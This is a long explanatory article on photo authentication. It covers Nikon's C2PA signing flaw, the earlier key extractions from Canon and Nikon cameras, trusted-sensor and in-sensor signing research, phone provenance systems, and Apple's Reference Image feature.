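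According to heise, Nikon switched off C2PA signature verification in its online systems for all its cameras. That didn't help anyone who checked a picture elsewhere, but Horshack told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could to deal with the flaw quickly and thoroughly.

No one is known to have used the flaw to deceive the public. heise thought the real damage was probably minor because few people were using Content Credentials yet. But Nikon gave honest photographers no way to separate their genuine pictures from possible fakes, so it withdrew its backing from both.

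In September 2025 heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* expected that a final solution would need new firmware, and Hogan predicted that one would come soon. But on 25 August 2026 Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that the authenticity service was still disabled. Nikon released firmware 2.01 for the Z6 III on 14 October, and the changes listed in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) don't mention C2PA. Makers don't always announce security fixes, so the update could include one, but by early December 2026 there was no report that the service had resumed.

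Nikon hasn't explained why a fix that looked simple has taken more than a year. It may be looking for other ways that data the sensor didn't capture could reach the signer. That would be the right thing to do, since blocking one menu option could leave other routes open elsewhere in the firmware. Meanwhile, C2PA closed its interim trust list at the end of 2025, so a revived service would presumably have to go through the conformance program to get full recognition.

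### The keys that ElcomSoft extracted

Nikon and Canon both sold signing cameras long before C2PA existed, and both systems failed for a different reason. On 30 November 2010, the Russian security company ElcomSoft announced that it had extracted signing keys from Canon cameras. ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010) says the company used the keys to sign altered pictures, which then passed the check in Canon's own verification kit. Canon had promised that its system would show whether images, including their location data, were unaltered. According to the announcement, the news agencies using it included the Associated Press.

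Computerworld reported that one of ElcomSoft's forged pictures showed an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the moon. Dmitry Sklyarov, the analyst behind the work, found that the secret part of Canon's calculation could be read from the memory of several camera models. Canon used an HMAC, a hash that also takes in a secret key. Unlike the signatures described so far, an HMAC is made and checked with the same secret, so Canon had to keep that secret safe in its checking equipment as well as in cameras that anyone could buy.

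Nikon's older system did use public-key signatures, but it was also broken a few months later. Katalov (2011) describes the design in *Nikon Image Authentication System*. The camera hashed the picture and its metadata separately with SHA-1, an older 160-bit hash function, and signed each hash with a 1,024-bit RSA key. Nikon's software then checked the two signatures with the public key. The design itself was sound, but the cameras protected the secret key so poorly that ElcomSoft extracted it and could then sign any image.

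Katalov, ElcomSoft's chief executive, lists nine affected models, from the D200 to the D3X, and writes as if losing a single key had compromised them all. If so, Nikon could not distrust one camera without distrusting the whole range. ElcomSoft says it told Nikon's American, European and Japanese offices and received only a stock reply advising it to contact its dealer. To repair the system, Nikon would have had to redesign how cameras store the key, issue a new one, and update the checking software to reject the old one.

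ElcomSoft sells password-recovery and forensic tools and had an obvious interest in publicity. But it published the forged pictures for both systems, so anyone with the makers' own checking software could test its main claim.

Schneier (2011), in *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, called Canon's system just as bad as Nikon's. Schneier also recalled co-authoring a paper fifteen years earlier that proposed limiting the harm from a stolen key with a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before it. If a camera's owner has regularly given someone else the latest hash, a thief who gets the key later can't insert a new picture among the earlier ones without breaking the links that follow. The chain gives much less protection against a forger who has had the camera since it was new, because that person can build a false sequence from the beginning.

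### A stolen key and an honest one

The fake pictures of the Soviet flag on the moon and the pug in the cockpit passed as genuine for reasons that have little in common, and fixing one problem does nothing for the other. To a viewer, the two failures look the same, because in both cases the maker's software or a public tool wrongly reported that the picture was genuine.

Once ElcomSoft had extracted the signing key from the camera, it no longer needed a camera to sign files. Anyone with a stolen key can sign any number of files on any computer, and can copy the key and pass it on. Storing the key in hardware that uses it but never releases it prevents this, and giving each camera a different key keeps one theft from discrediting the others.

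The signing key never left the Z6 III, but the camera used it to sign whatever data the firmware supplied. Every fake had to go through a real camera with a certificate on it, which limits the number of forgers and makes mass production awkward. Storing the key in a more secure chip would not have stopped the pug image from getting a valid signature. Preventing this kind of forgery requires making sure that the data reaching the signer came from the sensor.

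The failures also differ in how a maker can recover from them. If a maker knows when a key was stolen, it can reject signatures made after that date and still accept earlier ones, provided that trusted time-stamps show when each was made. Nikon couldn't do this in 2025, because the flaw had been in the firmware since the day the service opened. Each camera had its own certificate, but revoking only Horshack's would have left other cameras able to sign fakes in the same way.

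Designers learned the lesson of 2010 and 2011 fairly well. Signing cameras and phones increasingly keep their keys in protected hardware, and C2PA's assurance levels take key storage into account. Designers have given less attention to the data being signed, perhaps because a stolen key looks like a cryptographic problem and a bad input looks like an ordinary software bug. But as keys become harder to steal, forgers have more reason to target that data instead.

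In May, Canon (2026) returned to photo authentication, announcing a new C2PA-based system for the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II cameras, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The system issues certificates, applies trusted time-stamps and lets users verify a picture's history. Canon is offering it to news organisations, whose photographers are known to their editors and have jobs to lose, so the camera's owner is less of a threat than in an insurance claim. The camera still has to sign only what came through its lens.

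## Protecting the data between the sensor and the signing key

Nikon's Z6 III signed a picture that never came through its lens, even though its signing key stayed secure. Some remedies leave the sensor and the key where they are and protect the path between them, so that nobody can swap the data before it is signed. The tools come from ordinary computer security, where banks and film studios have long had to rely on devices their customers own.

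### Four tools and what each rules out

A hardware-held key is a secret key that a protected chip creates, stores and uses without ever releasing it. Attackers cannot copy such a key, as they did to break Canon's and Nikon's early systems, unless they extract it from the chip. But the chip will sign any hash that an authorised program sends it.

Secure boot makes a device start only software that its maker has approved. A small program built into the processor checks the maker's signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after, and so on until the operating system is running. If someone replaces a camera's firmware, the camera won't start. Secure boot can't catch a mistake like Nikon's in approved firmware, and it doesn't stop someone from taking control of the system once it is running.

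Attestation lets somebody far away find out what a device started. Many computers contain a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip with registers that ordinary software can't simply overwrite. As each program *p* is about to run, the chip joins the register's old value *r* to the program's hash and hashes the result:

$$r_i = H\big(r_{i-1} \,\|\, H(p_i)\big).$$

If someone changes one program, every later value changes too. The chip signs the final value, and the recipient compares it with the value the approved software should give. For media, C2PA describes a version where the hardware signs the application's data, such as the hash of a claim, together with statements about the application and the platform. This rules out impostors, such as a PC program posing as a phone's camera app, but it gives little evidence of what has happened to the device since it started.

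A trusted execution environment is a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from the main operating system. Programs inside it can hold keys and process a picture in memory that the operating system can't read or change, even if an intruder controls that system. The isolation doesn't show that the data was genuine when it arrived, and it works only if the chip's designers got the access rules right. *SensorGuard-RV* (Noori and Shepherd, 2026) mentions two cases where they didn't. On some Qualcomm chips, one isolated program could read from a sensor connection that another had opened, and insecure settings on some NXP chips let ordinary software get past the memory protection.

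### Trusted sensors in 2010

In *Trusted sensors*, a Microsoft patent that goes back to a 2010 application, Saroiu and Wolman (2014) applied these tools to phone sensors. They had noticed that developers avoided making apps whose users had a reason to cheat, since anyone could alter a photo or invent a GPS location before sending it. They proposed two designs.

The cheaper design needs no new hardware beyond a TPM. The owner's operating system and apps run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, with no direct access to the trusted sensors. A second virtual machine, which the owner can't open, reads the camera and the clock, has the TPM sign both readings, and passes the signed readings to the app that asked for them. If the owner's software then changes the picture, the signature no longer matches. The design fails if an intruder takes over the second virtual machine or the software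 that separates the two, although secure boot checks both at start-up.

In the more secure design, each sensor signs its own readings, so the phone's software no longer matters. Putting a secure clock in every sensor would be difficult, so Saroiu and Wolman use a counter in the TPM that only goes up. Suppose the GPS unit signs the time and place with counter value *c*₁, the camera signs a photo with *c*₂, and the GPS unit signs again with *c*₃. If *c*₁ < *c*₂ < *c*₃ and the two GPS times are less than a minute apart, the camera signed the photo within that minute. This is an early example of a time bracket, evidence that places a recording between two known moments.

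A checking service also has to know which sensors belong to which phone. In Saroiu and Wolman's design, the TPM and every sensor sign a random number from the service during registration. This works only if nobody has tampered with the phone before then. *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors*, by Liu, Saroiu and colleagues, later added software support for trusted readings from GPS units, cameras and microphones. According to Noori and Shepherd, the attestations in this later work also cover the code and sensor settings used to produce a reading.

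### Signing Right Away

Neither hardware-held keys nor secure boot protects the link between the sensor and the processor, which in most phones and cameras follows a standard called MIPI CSI-2. Jang points out that someone with widely available hardware could feed a fabricated video into this link, and the device would treat the video as its own camera's output. *Signing Right Away* is Jang's design for closing this gap, and it takes a picture through four steps:

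1. The sensor and the processor prove their identities to each other and agree on secret session keys. A substitute device can't complete this exchange.
2. The sensor encrypts each frame and adds a counter and an authentication tag, a short value computed from the frame, the counter and a session key. The processor recomputes the tag and rejects the frame if the two differ or if the counter has already appeared.
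3. A program in the trusted execution environment decrypts the frame and develops it into a JPEG.
4. The same environment writes a C2PA manifest, signs it with the device's key, and only then releases the picture to the main operating system.

In symbols, the tag on encrypted frame *C*ᵢ is

$$t_i = \operatorname{MAC}_k(i, C_i),$$

where *k* is the session key and *i* the counter. As with Canon's HMAC, whoever can check the tag can also make one, so a reader can't use it. The reader gets the manifest instead, which would state that the sensor authenticated itself, name the type of encryption, and give a time and location from protected hardware. It could also include an attestation showing which program did the signing.

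Someone checking such a picture still has to trust some of the device's software, though Jang writes that they don't. A program on the device writes the statement "Authentication: succeeded". They can confirm that the device's key signed the statement, and perhaps which program wrote it, but they have to rely on the maker for the program's quality. The isolated environment also has to develop the picture and run every camera function that affects it. But if Nikon had moved its multiple-exposure function there unchanged, the camera would still have signed the pug picture.

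Jang has built only a small part of this. The prototype connected a Sony camera module to a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer, through a programmable chip that computed a tag for each frame. The sensor's output was therefore unprotected until it reached the chip. The Raspberry Pi's receiver didn't support the usual way of sending such extra data, so Jang disguised the tag as image data and modified the receiving software to find it.

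Processing one frame of 1920 × 1232 pixels took about 10 million clock cycles, so video at 30 frames per second would need 300 million cycles per second, more than the circuit could manage. Jang concludes that programmable chips of this type are too slow for real-time use and that dedicated encryption hardware is necessary.

That conclusion is broader than the experiment supports, because the prototype shows only that one particular circuit was slow. The tag used AES, a cipher that works on 128-bit blocks. At 10 bits per pixel, a frame contains 184,800 blocks, so the prototype spent about 54 cycles on each. A common hardware design needs about 11, which would reduce the load at 30 frames per second to roughly 61 million cycles per second.

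The handshake, the encryption, the isolated processing and the C2PA output are still only stages on Jang's roadmap, which ends with a "secure capture mode" on commercial phones. Some of these parts are already available. The MIPI Alliance, which maintains the link standard, released a security framework in October 2024 with mutual authentication, tags and optional encryption. The framework was mainly for cars, whose computers have to rely on their cameras, and its protection ends at the processor. Jang also credits Truepic with demonstrating a similar system, including isolated signing, on Qualcomm phone chips in 2020.

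### Making every packet checkable

Noori and Shepherd, who work at Durham University, try to remove more software from the trusted path. In their prototype, trusted firmware sets up the sensor once and then flips a switch that nobody can reverse without restarting the device. From then on, only a simple hardware controller can talk to the sensor. It encrypts each reading and sends it out as a packet

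$$P = (s, C, T),$$

where *s* is a sequence number, *C* the encrypted reading and *T* an authentication tag. Ordinary software carries the packet through ordinary memory, but it never has the key. A special processor instruction checks the tag and the sequence number and releases the reading only if both are correct. A new random value at each start-up prevents someone from replaying packets from an earlier session.

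In Saroiu and Wolman's cheaper design, the virtual machine must behave correctly the whole time it handles a reading. In SensorGuard-RV, even malicious software moving a packet can only lose or delay it.

The team built the system on a programmable chip with an accelerometer, a sensor that measures movement. A verified reading took 5,191 clock cycles, or 52 millionths of a second, to reach the processor. Reading the sensor took 4,901 of those cycles, while encryption and decryption took only 30. The protected version handled 5.3% more readings per second than a conventional one, probably because the dedicated controller replaced slow software. But estimated power use rose from 118 to 368 milliwatts, which would matter in a small battery-powered device. In tests, the instruction rejected packets with altered or incomplete tags, though the team hasn't formally verified the design.

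Protecting a camera's data this way would be much harder. Each 24-byte packet carries only 4 bytes of data, so the 42-million-byte frame from the earlier example would need 10.5 million packets, totaling 252 million bytes. Larger packets would fix this, but the team would have to redesign the encryption and decryption units. SensorGuard-RV also assumes the sensor and its wiring are trustworthy and excludes physical attacks, so it doesn't protect the part of the path Jang worries about most. It delivers a verified reading to a program on the same device, so something else would have to sign the picture for outsiders to verify.

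### What phones and capture apps do now

Google's Pixel 10 is closer to Saroiu and Wolman's cheaper design. *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust* (Lynch and Hanna, 2025) describes how Google protects the signing key. The phone's Titan M2 security chip creates a key for the Pixel Camera app, and the phone sends an attestation to Google's certificate service. The attestation shows that the request comes from a genuine phone running a certified version of Android that started securely. It also shows how recent the phone's security updates are and which app asked for the key. Google issues a certificate only if all of these checks pass.

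In Google's solution, each key signs only one picture, because a shared key would let anyone link a photo that someone posts anonymously to one posted under their real name. To address the same problem, Saroiu and Wolman suggested letting users remove signatures or attest anonymously. With Google's solution, however, if someone takes over a phone and signs fakes with it, nobody can use the keys to find the other pictures it signed. The phone gets its offline timestamps from a separate clock that the owner can't set and that runs until the phone loses power.

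These protections earned the app C2PA's higher assurance level. But Lynch and Hanna say that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, which depends on up-to-date patches. They describe protections for the start-up chain, the app's identity, the key and the clock, but none for the pixels between the sensor and the app. Google says it is working with C2PA on future assurance levels that reach deeper into the hardware.

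Other companies' camera apps can't change the phone, so they rely on app attestation, in which Apple or Google confirms that a key belongs to a particular app on a genuine device. Succinct makes ZCAM, a toolkit for camera apps. Succinct's trust model, *Security*, guarantees that a genuine device signed the photo, that the key belonged to a specific app, and that nobody has changed the photo since. These guarantees assume that nobody can extract keys from the hardware and that Apple attests honestly. Succinct is still planning Android support.

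ZCAM's public interface has no function for signing an existing file, so a developer who uses it as intended can't repeat Nikon's mistake. Succinct acknowledges that someone could still alter the toolkit to sign other images. Every photo therefore carries the identity of the app that signed it, and Succinct says checkers should accept only apps on an approved list. Whoever vets the apps for that list then has to catch any that use an altered toolkit.

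The list doesn't help if the approved app runs on a phone whose owner has removed the maker's restrictions. Succinct calls this the highest risk, because the owner can then interfere with the camera's data or with the app while it runs. Apple's attestation makes this somewhat harder, and Succinct is adding its own detection. Succinct also acknowledges that an unmodified phone will sign a photograph of a screen.

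### Owners who take control of their phones

The security researcher David Buchanan (2026) argues in *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* that whoever controls a phone can have its protected key sign any file without extracting the key. Attestation may not reveal the problem, since the phone can still report a proper start-up and current updates. Buchanan therefore considers C2PA on Android broken in a way that nobody can realistically patch. Google can fix software flaws, if not always in time, but most hardware weaknesses in phones already sold will remain.

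Buchanan chose Android because it had the highest C2PA rating, and supported the argument with an AI-generated image that carries a Pixel Camera signature. A video that no camera had recorded also got YouTube's "captured with a camera" label, which Google apparently removed soon after. These examples show that such forgery is possible. The claim that it can't be prevented is harder to judge, because makers can add defences to new phones, and even some existing ones, that make them harder to take control of. Buchanan accepts that this is possible in theory but doubts it will happen in practice.

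The usual reply is that most people who want to pass off a fake won't go to this trouble. In *C2PA only works if everything is signed*, Goedecke had already granted that technical users would get around the protections, but still expected signing to help because most users aren't that sophisticated. An Android Authority reporter made some basic attempts to fake a Pixel 10's credentials and failed every time, which is a little evidence for this. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, one commenter on Buchanan's essay guessed that signing would defeat 99.9% of malicious users.

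Others on the forum disagreed. A commenter who appears to be Buchanan pointed out that forgers wouldn't need any skill if they could pay someone to sign fakes for them. That weakens the reply considerably, because what skilled people charge would then matter more than how many of them there are. Another argued that a badge that is right 99.9% of the time is worse than an unreliable one, because people learn to trust it, which makes the remaining fakes more convincing.

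The disagreement is easier to follow with Bayes' rule, which says how much a signature should change the odds that a picture is real. The odds before seeing the signature have to be multiplied by

$$\frac{P(\text{signed} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{signed} \mid \text{fake})}.$$

Suppose half of all genuine photographs are signed, and forgers can get a signature on only one fake in a thousand. A genuine photograph is then 0.5 ÷ 0.001 = 500 times as likely to be signed as a fake, so a signature is strong evidence. But suppose only an intelligence service would bother to fake a particular picture, and it can get a signature nine times out of ten. The ratio is then 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56, and the signature gives no reason to believe the picture. These numbers are made up, but the same signature can deserve very different amounts of trust depending on who might have wanted to fake the picture.

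Buchanan is mostly concerned with the second case. Governments and phone-forensics companies can collect unpublished flaws, and their fakes would do the most damage. For an online marketplace that wants to discourage fake photographs of sofas, Goedecke's view seems right, at least until a signing service becomes cheap. For footage of an atrocity, an editor should treat a phone's signature as one clue and ask for others, such as the source's identity or recordings from other people.

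Buchanan expected Apple to have an advantage because it controls both its phones' hardware and software, and thought forgers might then turn to photographing screens. Apple's system was still a rumour, but the company announced it two weeks later. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, welcomed the news after more than a decade of arguing that cameras should have such a feature.

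## Signing inside the sensor

Buchanan's argument applies to any phone whose signing key accepts data from software, because an owner who controls the software also controls what the key signs. In-sensor signing prevents this by putting the key on the sensor chip, which signs each recording before any other component receives it.

In an image sensor, light frees electrical charge in each pixel, an amplifier turns the charge into a voltage, and an analogue-to-digital converter turns the voltage into a number. A signing sensor adds a unit after the converter to hash the numbers and sign the hash. The chip then sends out the raw frame *R* with its signature.

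In Nikon's Z6 III, the frame travels unsigned over a link, through working memory and sometimes onto a memory card. With a signing sensor, those parts can still lose or damage the frame, but any change breaks the signature. Neither a device wired in place of the sensor nor a program that alters frames in memory has the signing key. The raw file behind Horshack's picture of a pug in the cockpit would have had no sensor signature, so a checking program could have rejected it. The owner's control over the camera's clock remains a problem, because the sensor doesn't measure time.

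In Jang's design, the sensor also adds an authentication tag to each frame, but only the device's own processor can check the tag. A public-key signature, by contrast, can stay with the frame, and an editor in another country can check it years later.

The signature covers only the raw data, so a signing sensor needs a second system to link the developed picture to the signed frame.

### A signing chip after the converter

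*On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025), a position paper, proposes adding an "Authenticity Signature Chip" to cameras and microphones directly after the analogue-to-digital converter. Kherraz didn't build the chip. He argues that AI watermarks, the hidden marks that some generators put in their output, are weak because people can remove or forge them, and because they only help if nearly every AI provider uses them. Every real recording, however, has passed through a sensor, and there are far fewer sensor and camera makers to regulate than people running AI models.

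Kherraz also thinks C2PA doesn't go far enough, because it leaves viewers to decide whether they trust the signer, which doesn't help when a picture comes from a stranger. If the chip signs the picture, viewers have to trust the device but not the person using it.

In the proposal, each chip has its own key, and manufacturers need a licence to use the design, so the certificate issuers can identify every manufacturer. C2PA manifests would record any later edits. Kherraz cites Blu-ray as a precedent. Makers of Blu-ray players need a licence to obtain the keys that unlock the discs, and the licensing body can revoke a hacked player's key so that it can't play new releases.

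This precedent is less encouraging than Kherraz suggests. Hackers published Blu-ray keys in 2007, and the licensing body had to withdraw the keys of some PC players. A software update can replace a player's withdrawn key, and its owner's old discs still work, but if a camera's key leaks, every picture it has signed is in doubt. Kherraz also wants the chip's design to be proprietary. But a licensing body can control who gets certificates without keeping the design secret, and outsiders find flaws more easily in a design they can read.

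As a more practical alternative, Kherraz suggests putting the signing unit in the image processor. That would be cheaper, but it leaves the link from the sensor unprotected. PetaPixel's *Researchers Come Up With Foolproof Method to Certify Real Photos* (2026) cites Fast Company, which described the same weakness in Leica and Sony cameras and thought it would be hard but possible to exploit.

Kherraz expects that a microphone chip would have to sign at the sampling rate for listeners to verify live audio. That would be a heavy load at 48,000 samples per second, and it seems unnecessary. The chip can instead hash each tenth of a second of sound and sign the hash, much as ONVIF cameras do with groups of video frames.

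One key per chip would threaten privacy by letting anyone link a journalist's pictures to one another, and a key shared by many chips would let one hacked device discredit them all. Kherraz therefore prefers giving each chip a set of keys and having it pick one at random for each picture.

Giving a chip many keys protects its owner's anonymity less than it may seem to. Suppose a chip has 100 keys and picks one at random for each picture, and its owner posts 20 pictures anonymously. There are 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs of pictures, and each pair has a 1 in 100 chance of sharing a key, so on average about two pairs will match. If someone compromises the chip, all 100 keys must be revoked, which requires a record of which keys belong to the same chip. Google's Pixel 10 avoids matching pairs by using a new key for every picture.

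### What signing costs the sensor

A signature covers a 32-byte hash, so signing takes the same amount of computation for a 42-million-byte frame as for a second of sound. Most of the computation is hashing. SHA-256 processes data in blocks of 64 bytes, and a simple hardware unit needs about 64 clock cycles for each block, or roughly one cycle per byte. Hashing a frame takes about 42 million cycles, or 0.21 seconds at 200 million cycles per second.

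That is fast enough for single photographs. For a burst of 30 frames per second, the chip would need 1.26 billion cycles per second, or seven such units working side by side. Each unit could hash one strip of the frame, and the chip would sign a hash of the strip hashes. These are rough figures for a plain design, and a maker could hash faster with more silicon.

The added circuits take up chip area that could otherwise hold pixels. Many modern sensors reduce this problem by stacking the pixels on a second layer of silicon that holds the logic. The hashing also uses power, and the resulting heat does more harm in a sensor than elsewhere in a camera because it adds noise to the picture. A sensor could limit both the power use and the heat by signing only when the user asks for it.

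Signing inside the sensor also complicates manufacturing. The sensor needs a source of random numbers to create its key and somewhere to store the key when the power is off. A production line designed for light-sensitive pixels may not offer either. The factory also has to read out each sensor's public key and have it certified, so each sensor has its own identity and is no longer an interchangeable part.

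If the signing unit is a fixed circuit, the maker also can't change the algorithm after selling the device. This matters because some people suspect that P-256 is weak. A maker can update a phone's software within weeks, but the owner may keep the sensor for five years or more.

### A chip that signed heart-cell voltages

A team from ETH Zurich and the Institute of Molecular and Clinical Ophthalmology Basel (IOB) published a working signing sensor in *Nature Electronics* in March 2026. Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues (2026), in *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation*, describe a single chip with a sensor, a hashing unit and a signing unit. The hashing unit works continuously. It takes the recording in pieces, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and the signing unit signs the hash of each one:

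$$h_i = H(x_i), \qquad \sigma_i = \operatorname{Sign}_{sk}(h_i).$$

The system then uploads the signed hashes to a trusted public repository, such as a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. Someone who later receives piece *x*ᵢ can hash it, find its entry and check the signature. The recording can stay private because nobody can recover the data from a hash. The entry also shows that the piece existed by the time of the upload.

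The team made the published proof-of-concept chip in 180-nanometre technology, which chip makers introduced around 1999. It recorded voltages from heart muscle cells, using electrodes placed outside the cells, and is not a camera. Press reports have made this easy to miss. PetaPixel ran a headline about a foolproof way to certify photographs, and the Australian magazine Capture printed a graphic, credited to team member Felix Franke, in which a camera films an event and its sensor chip signs the footage. The graphic shows what the team hopes to achieve.

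Heart cells are a natural subject for this group because Franke heads IOB's Quantitative Visual Physiology Group, and the other scientific contact in IOB's *As deepfakes rise, a chip could bring back trust* works in biosystems engineering at ETH Zurich. The paper opens with the problem of forged data in both science and journalism. A laboratory could use such a chip to show a journal that its measurements came from an instrument rather than a spreadsheet.

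A camera would be much more demanding. Sampling one electrode 20,000 times a second at 10 bits, which is typical for such recordings, produces 25,000 bytes per second. At that rate, it would take 28 minutes to produce as much data as a single 42-million-byte camera frame. Electrode chips often read many channels at once, which makes the difference smaller, but the experiment still doesn't test whether the hashing could keep up with a camera. However, the prototype used old technology, and the same circuits would be far smaller and use less energy on a modern chip. The prototype mainly shows that a sensor and the circuits for signing its output can share one piece of silicon.

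A hash that no longer matches shows that the file has changed, but not what changed or whether the change matters. Altering a face and brightening the file both produce the same mismatch. Some of the coverage also overstates what the signature can reveal, including Capture's claim that changing a face or altering a background will leave detectable traces.

A public repository doesn't show whose key made a signature either, so somebody has to keep a list of the keys inside genuine sensors. Digitec, a Swiss online shop with its own technology magazine, noted that manufacturers would have to adapt their devices and agree on common standards for the register. It left open whether this was realistic. Competing camera makers took years to agree on C2PA, which requires much less of their hardware.

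### Apple's case against signing late

Six months later, Apple put in-sensor signing into a mass-market product without waiting for a common standard. In a post of 15 September on its security research site, Apple (2026) sets three requirements for a system that certifies photographs. First, the finished picture must faithfully show what the sensor captured, and the public must be able to verify the steps in between. Second, the system must withstand tampering with the sensor or the phone's software, and if a fake gets through anyway, Apple must be able to revoke it. Third, an outsider must not be able to tell that two pictures came from the same device.

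Apple says that C2PA-based systems attach their records after capture, so a compromise anywhere in the editing chain can corrupt the result without viewers being able to tell. It also says that when earlier systems sign at the end of the processing software, someone could inject false pixel data into the link from the sensor, or take over the operating system and change the picture completely before the device signs it. Signed raw values aren't a viewable picture, so Apple creates a signed "digital negative" on the phone and then develops it in its data centres.

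The point about the link and the operating system is sound, and Buchanan had made much of the same point about Android two weeks before Apple's announcement. The broader criticism is less fair. C2PA is a format for records and doesn't specify where in a device the signing happens, so a maker could combine a signing sensor with a C2PA manifest, as Kherraz proposed. Viewers can also detect some failures, including any later change to the signed parts of a file.

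Apple also objects that existing systems can tie a picture to a public identity. Some cameras can, but Google had already designed the Pixel 10 to avoid this. Apple believes no other commercial system meets its three requirements, but it wrote those requirements itself when it already had its own product.

### Two keys and two signatures

In the factory, Apple's sensor creates a P-256 key pair. According to Apple, the private key never leaves the sensor. Apple reads out the public key and certifies it. The Secure Enclave, a separate processor in Apple's chips that keeps keys away from the main operating system, has its own key. Husain and Nguyen explain that Apple then records the identities of the sensor and the Secure Enclave together in a signed device manifest, which is unrelated to the manifests that C2PA attaches to files.

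The photographer turns on the feature in the phone's settings and picks Reference mode in the Camera app. The sensor then goes through a secure boot into a capture mode that signs the pixel data immediately after capture and prevents the sensor's firmware from modifying the data. In the Z6 III, by contrast, the firmware could blend two frames before anything was signed.

Apple's launch announcement says the new sensor "can sign every pixel it sees", and MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* describes signing "at the pixel level". That could suggest millions of signatures. In Husain and Nguyen's account there is one signature over the whole frame:

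$$\sigma_S = \operatorname{Sign}_{sk_S}(R \,\|\, h).$$

Here *h* is a hash of the timestamp and manifest data. The sensor joins *h* to the raw frame *R* before signing. The subscript *S* marks the sensor's key and signature.

Some facts about a photograph originate outside the sensor, such as the focal length and the boundaries of the digital zoom. The Secure Enclave signs these, together with a hash of the sensor's signature:

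$$\sigma_E = \operatorname{Sign}_{sk_E}(H(\sigma_S) \,\|\, M),$$

where *M* is the outside metadata and *E* marks the Secure Enclave's key and signature. Including *H*(σ_S) ties the metadata to one particular frame. Without it, someone could take the signed focal length from one photograph and attach it to another.

The second signature is weaker evidence than the first. The Secure Enclave didn't measure the focal length itself, so its signature shows only that the value hasn't changed since signing. Apple's safeguard is that the outside metadata can't alter the pixel values. A wrong focal length therefore couldn't put a different object in the frame, though it could still mislead someone who uses the picture to work out how far away an object was.

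The device manifest lists which sensor belongs with which Secure Enclave. A program that checks it will reject a frame signed by the sensor in one iPhone and the Secure Enclave in another, even though both signatures are valid. A repairer who replaces a broken camera module will probably need Apple to issue a new manifest before Reference mode works again.

If this works as Apple describes, an owner who takes over the phone's operating system still can't give the sensor a picture to sign, because the sensor signs only what its own pixels have just measured. The threat is realistic, since MacRumors reported that hackers jailbroke, or removed the software restrictions from, Apple's folding iPhone Duo on the day it went on sale. A similar break-in on the iPhone 18 Pro shouldn't be enough to forge a digital negative.

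The phone saves the frame, both signatures and the time evidence in a DNG file, a common format for raw photographs, and links it to the ordinary photo. According to Rechsteiner's (2026) *Apple Reference Image*, on the Swiss site macprime, the owner can keep this negative on the phone indefinitely or pass it on undeveloped. Apple's privacy promise covers the developed pictures, but someone who receives two negatives from the same phone can presumably tell that they came from one sensor, because both carry the same device manifest.

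### Who vouches for the picture

A late-signing C2PA camera, the ETH Zurich and IOB chip, and Apple's system differ in what they sign, where they sign it, and whom the viewer has to trust.

| | C2PA camera such as the Z6 III | ETH Zurich and IOB chip | Apple Reference Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device signs | The finished picture and the statements about it | Hashes of successive pieces of the recording | The raw frame, then metadata from outside the sensor |
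| Where it signs | In or near the image processor, after development | On the sensor chip | On the sensor chip, then in the Secure Enclave |
| Who vouches | A certificate issuer on a trust list | A public repository for the hashes, and whoever lists the genuine keys | Apple, for the sensor, the phone and the developed picture |

According to the passages quoted in Tsai's (2026) *Apple Reference Image*, Apple's data centres check and develop a negative, and then Apple's own signing service signs the resulting picture. The photographer never needs a public credential. Viewers of a developed picture see Apple's signature instead of the sensor's, which solves the problem that Kherraz tried to solve with sets of keys. However, viewers depend on Apple at every step, and a rival phone maker can't simply join the scheme.

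In theory, the ETH Zurich and IOB chip spreads this responsibility more widely. Anyone could run a copy of the repository, and a recording could remain verifiable even if the sensor's maker went out of business. The chip also hashes a continuous stream, which suits sound and video, whereas Apple's mode takes single photographs. But Apple's system is on sale and produces a viewable picture.

### Where Reference mode is available

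Apple presented the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max on 9 September 2026 and began selling them on 18 September. Prices start at $1,199, according to Thurrott's *Apple’s iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max Are Coming on September 18*. Reference mode works only with the Main camera on these two models, so telephoto, ultra-wide and selfie shots can't have a signed negative. The mode is also off by default, and a photographer who hasn't selected it when something unexpected happens gets an ordinary photo.

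Gregory's organisation WITNESS and the Guardian Project began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, partly because people kept dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. They wanted an "Eyewitness Mode" on every camera, and raised the idea with Apple around 2016 or 2017. Most people who film in such places won't own a $1,199 phone for years, so at first the mode is likely to be more useful to professional photographers and journalists in rich countries.

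Regulation further limits who can use the feature. MacRumors reports that it was unavailable in China at launch because of regulatory requirements. In the European Union, iPhone 18 Pro owners couldn't take reference images at launch, though people there could develop and view them. A French news agency could therefore check an American freelancer's reference image, but its own staff couldn't take one in Paris.

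Rechsteiner notes that viewing the images also requires iOS 27, iPadOS 27 or macOS 27. Apple lets other developers display them in their own apps on those systems. A picture editor with a Windows PC would need an Apple device to view them.

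## Turning signed sensor data into a viewable photograph

An image sensor that signs at capture signs the raw frame, which a news site can't publish. A computer first has to develop the frame into a viewable photograph, and the sensor's signature doesn't match that photograph.

Most sensors have a red, green or blue filter over each pixel. A frame of 24 million pixels therefore contains 24 million measurements, but the finished picture needs 72 million values, one for each colour at each pixel. Demosaicing estimates the other 48 million from neighbouring pixels. If a red pixel has green neighbours that read 100, 104, 110 and 114, a simple program averages them and gives it a green value of 107. A better program detects edges first and may produce a different value. Lens-shading correction then brightens the corners, which the lens leaves darker. Tone mapping reduces the 16,384 possible levels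 of a 14-bit measurement to the 256 levels of an ordinary JPEG, and compression removes fine detail that people barely notice.

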